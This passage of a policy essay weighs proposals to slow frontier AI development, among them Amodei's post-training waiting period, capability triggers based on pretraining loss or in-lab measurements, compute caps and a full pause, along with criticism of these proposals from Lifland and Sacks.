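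Anthropic has also postponed the start of its next large training run by six weeks. In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. He thinks the true delay is slightly longer. Waiting before using a finished AI model delays these capabilities more, because it repeatedly interrupts the feedback loop.

The estimates for the 60–90 day wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, which could leave a loophole. For example, if the rule applied only to gains of four points or more on Epoch's index over the previous model, a company could make repeated three-point improvements and never have to wait. Regulators could close this loophole by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a waiting period.

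Companies would still need a reliable measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before it receives further training. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss an excellent research tool but points out that it doesn't capture anything a model learns from reinforcement learning. Companies have used much more reinforcement learning since 2024, so a limit based on loss alone could miss much of the progress it was supposed to control.

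A trigger could instead be based on what happens inside the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The first measurement is closest to the danger Amodei describes, but it is hard to check. Even with unusually good access to Anthropic, METR found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain how to interpret it.

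Partly for this reason, Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies can use for AI research. He expects disputes over whether a particular model is too dangerous, because so little is known about how to measure the risk. An inspector can count chips more easily than she can judge a model's abilities. A limit on chips wouldn't stop researchers from finding better algorithms, but they could run fewer experiments to look for them.

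Lifland also thinks a short domestic slowdown isn't enough. He wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years, much longer than the US lead over China. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose the benefits. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. So they disagree partly about how hard it is to make AI safe, and a 90-day wait won't settle that.

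David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has the opposite complaint. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that he called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that help big companies by burdening their smaller rivals. He argues that large labs can absorb the fixed costs and that the plan doesn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. His concern is reasonable for compulsory audits and risk assessments, but less convincing for the waiting period, which would apply only to frontier models used to build better ones. As VandeHei and Allen note, Congress had passed no new laws in the 11 weeks after Amodei's September essay, so any wait is voluntary for now.

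A trigger also has to leave enough time to respond. If a government needs a year to act and the feedback loop finishes in six months, a trigger set at full automation of AI research comes too late. It would have to be set earlier, perhaps when AI does half the research, which would cause more false alarms. The planner can use similar triggers for her own money, for example by deciding now which slow projects she would stop funding if outside evaluators found that AI progress had tripled in speed. None of these triggers would help much against the kind of breakthrough Byrnes expects, because nobody would be measuring the new algorithm before it worked. For that case, she has to pay in advance for whatever preparation she wants.
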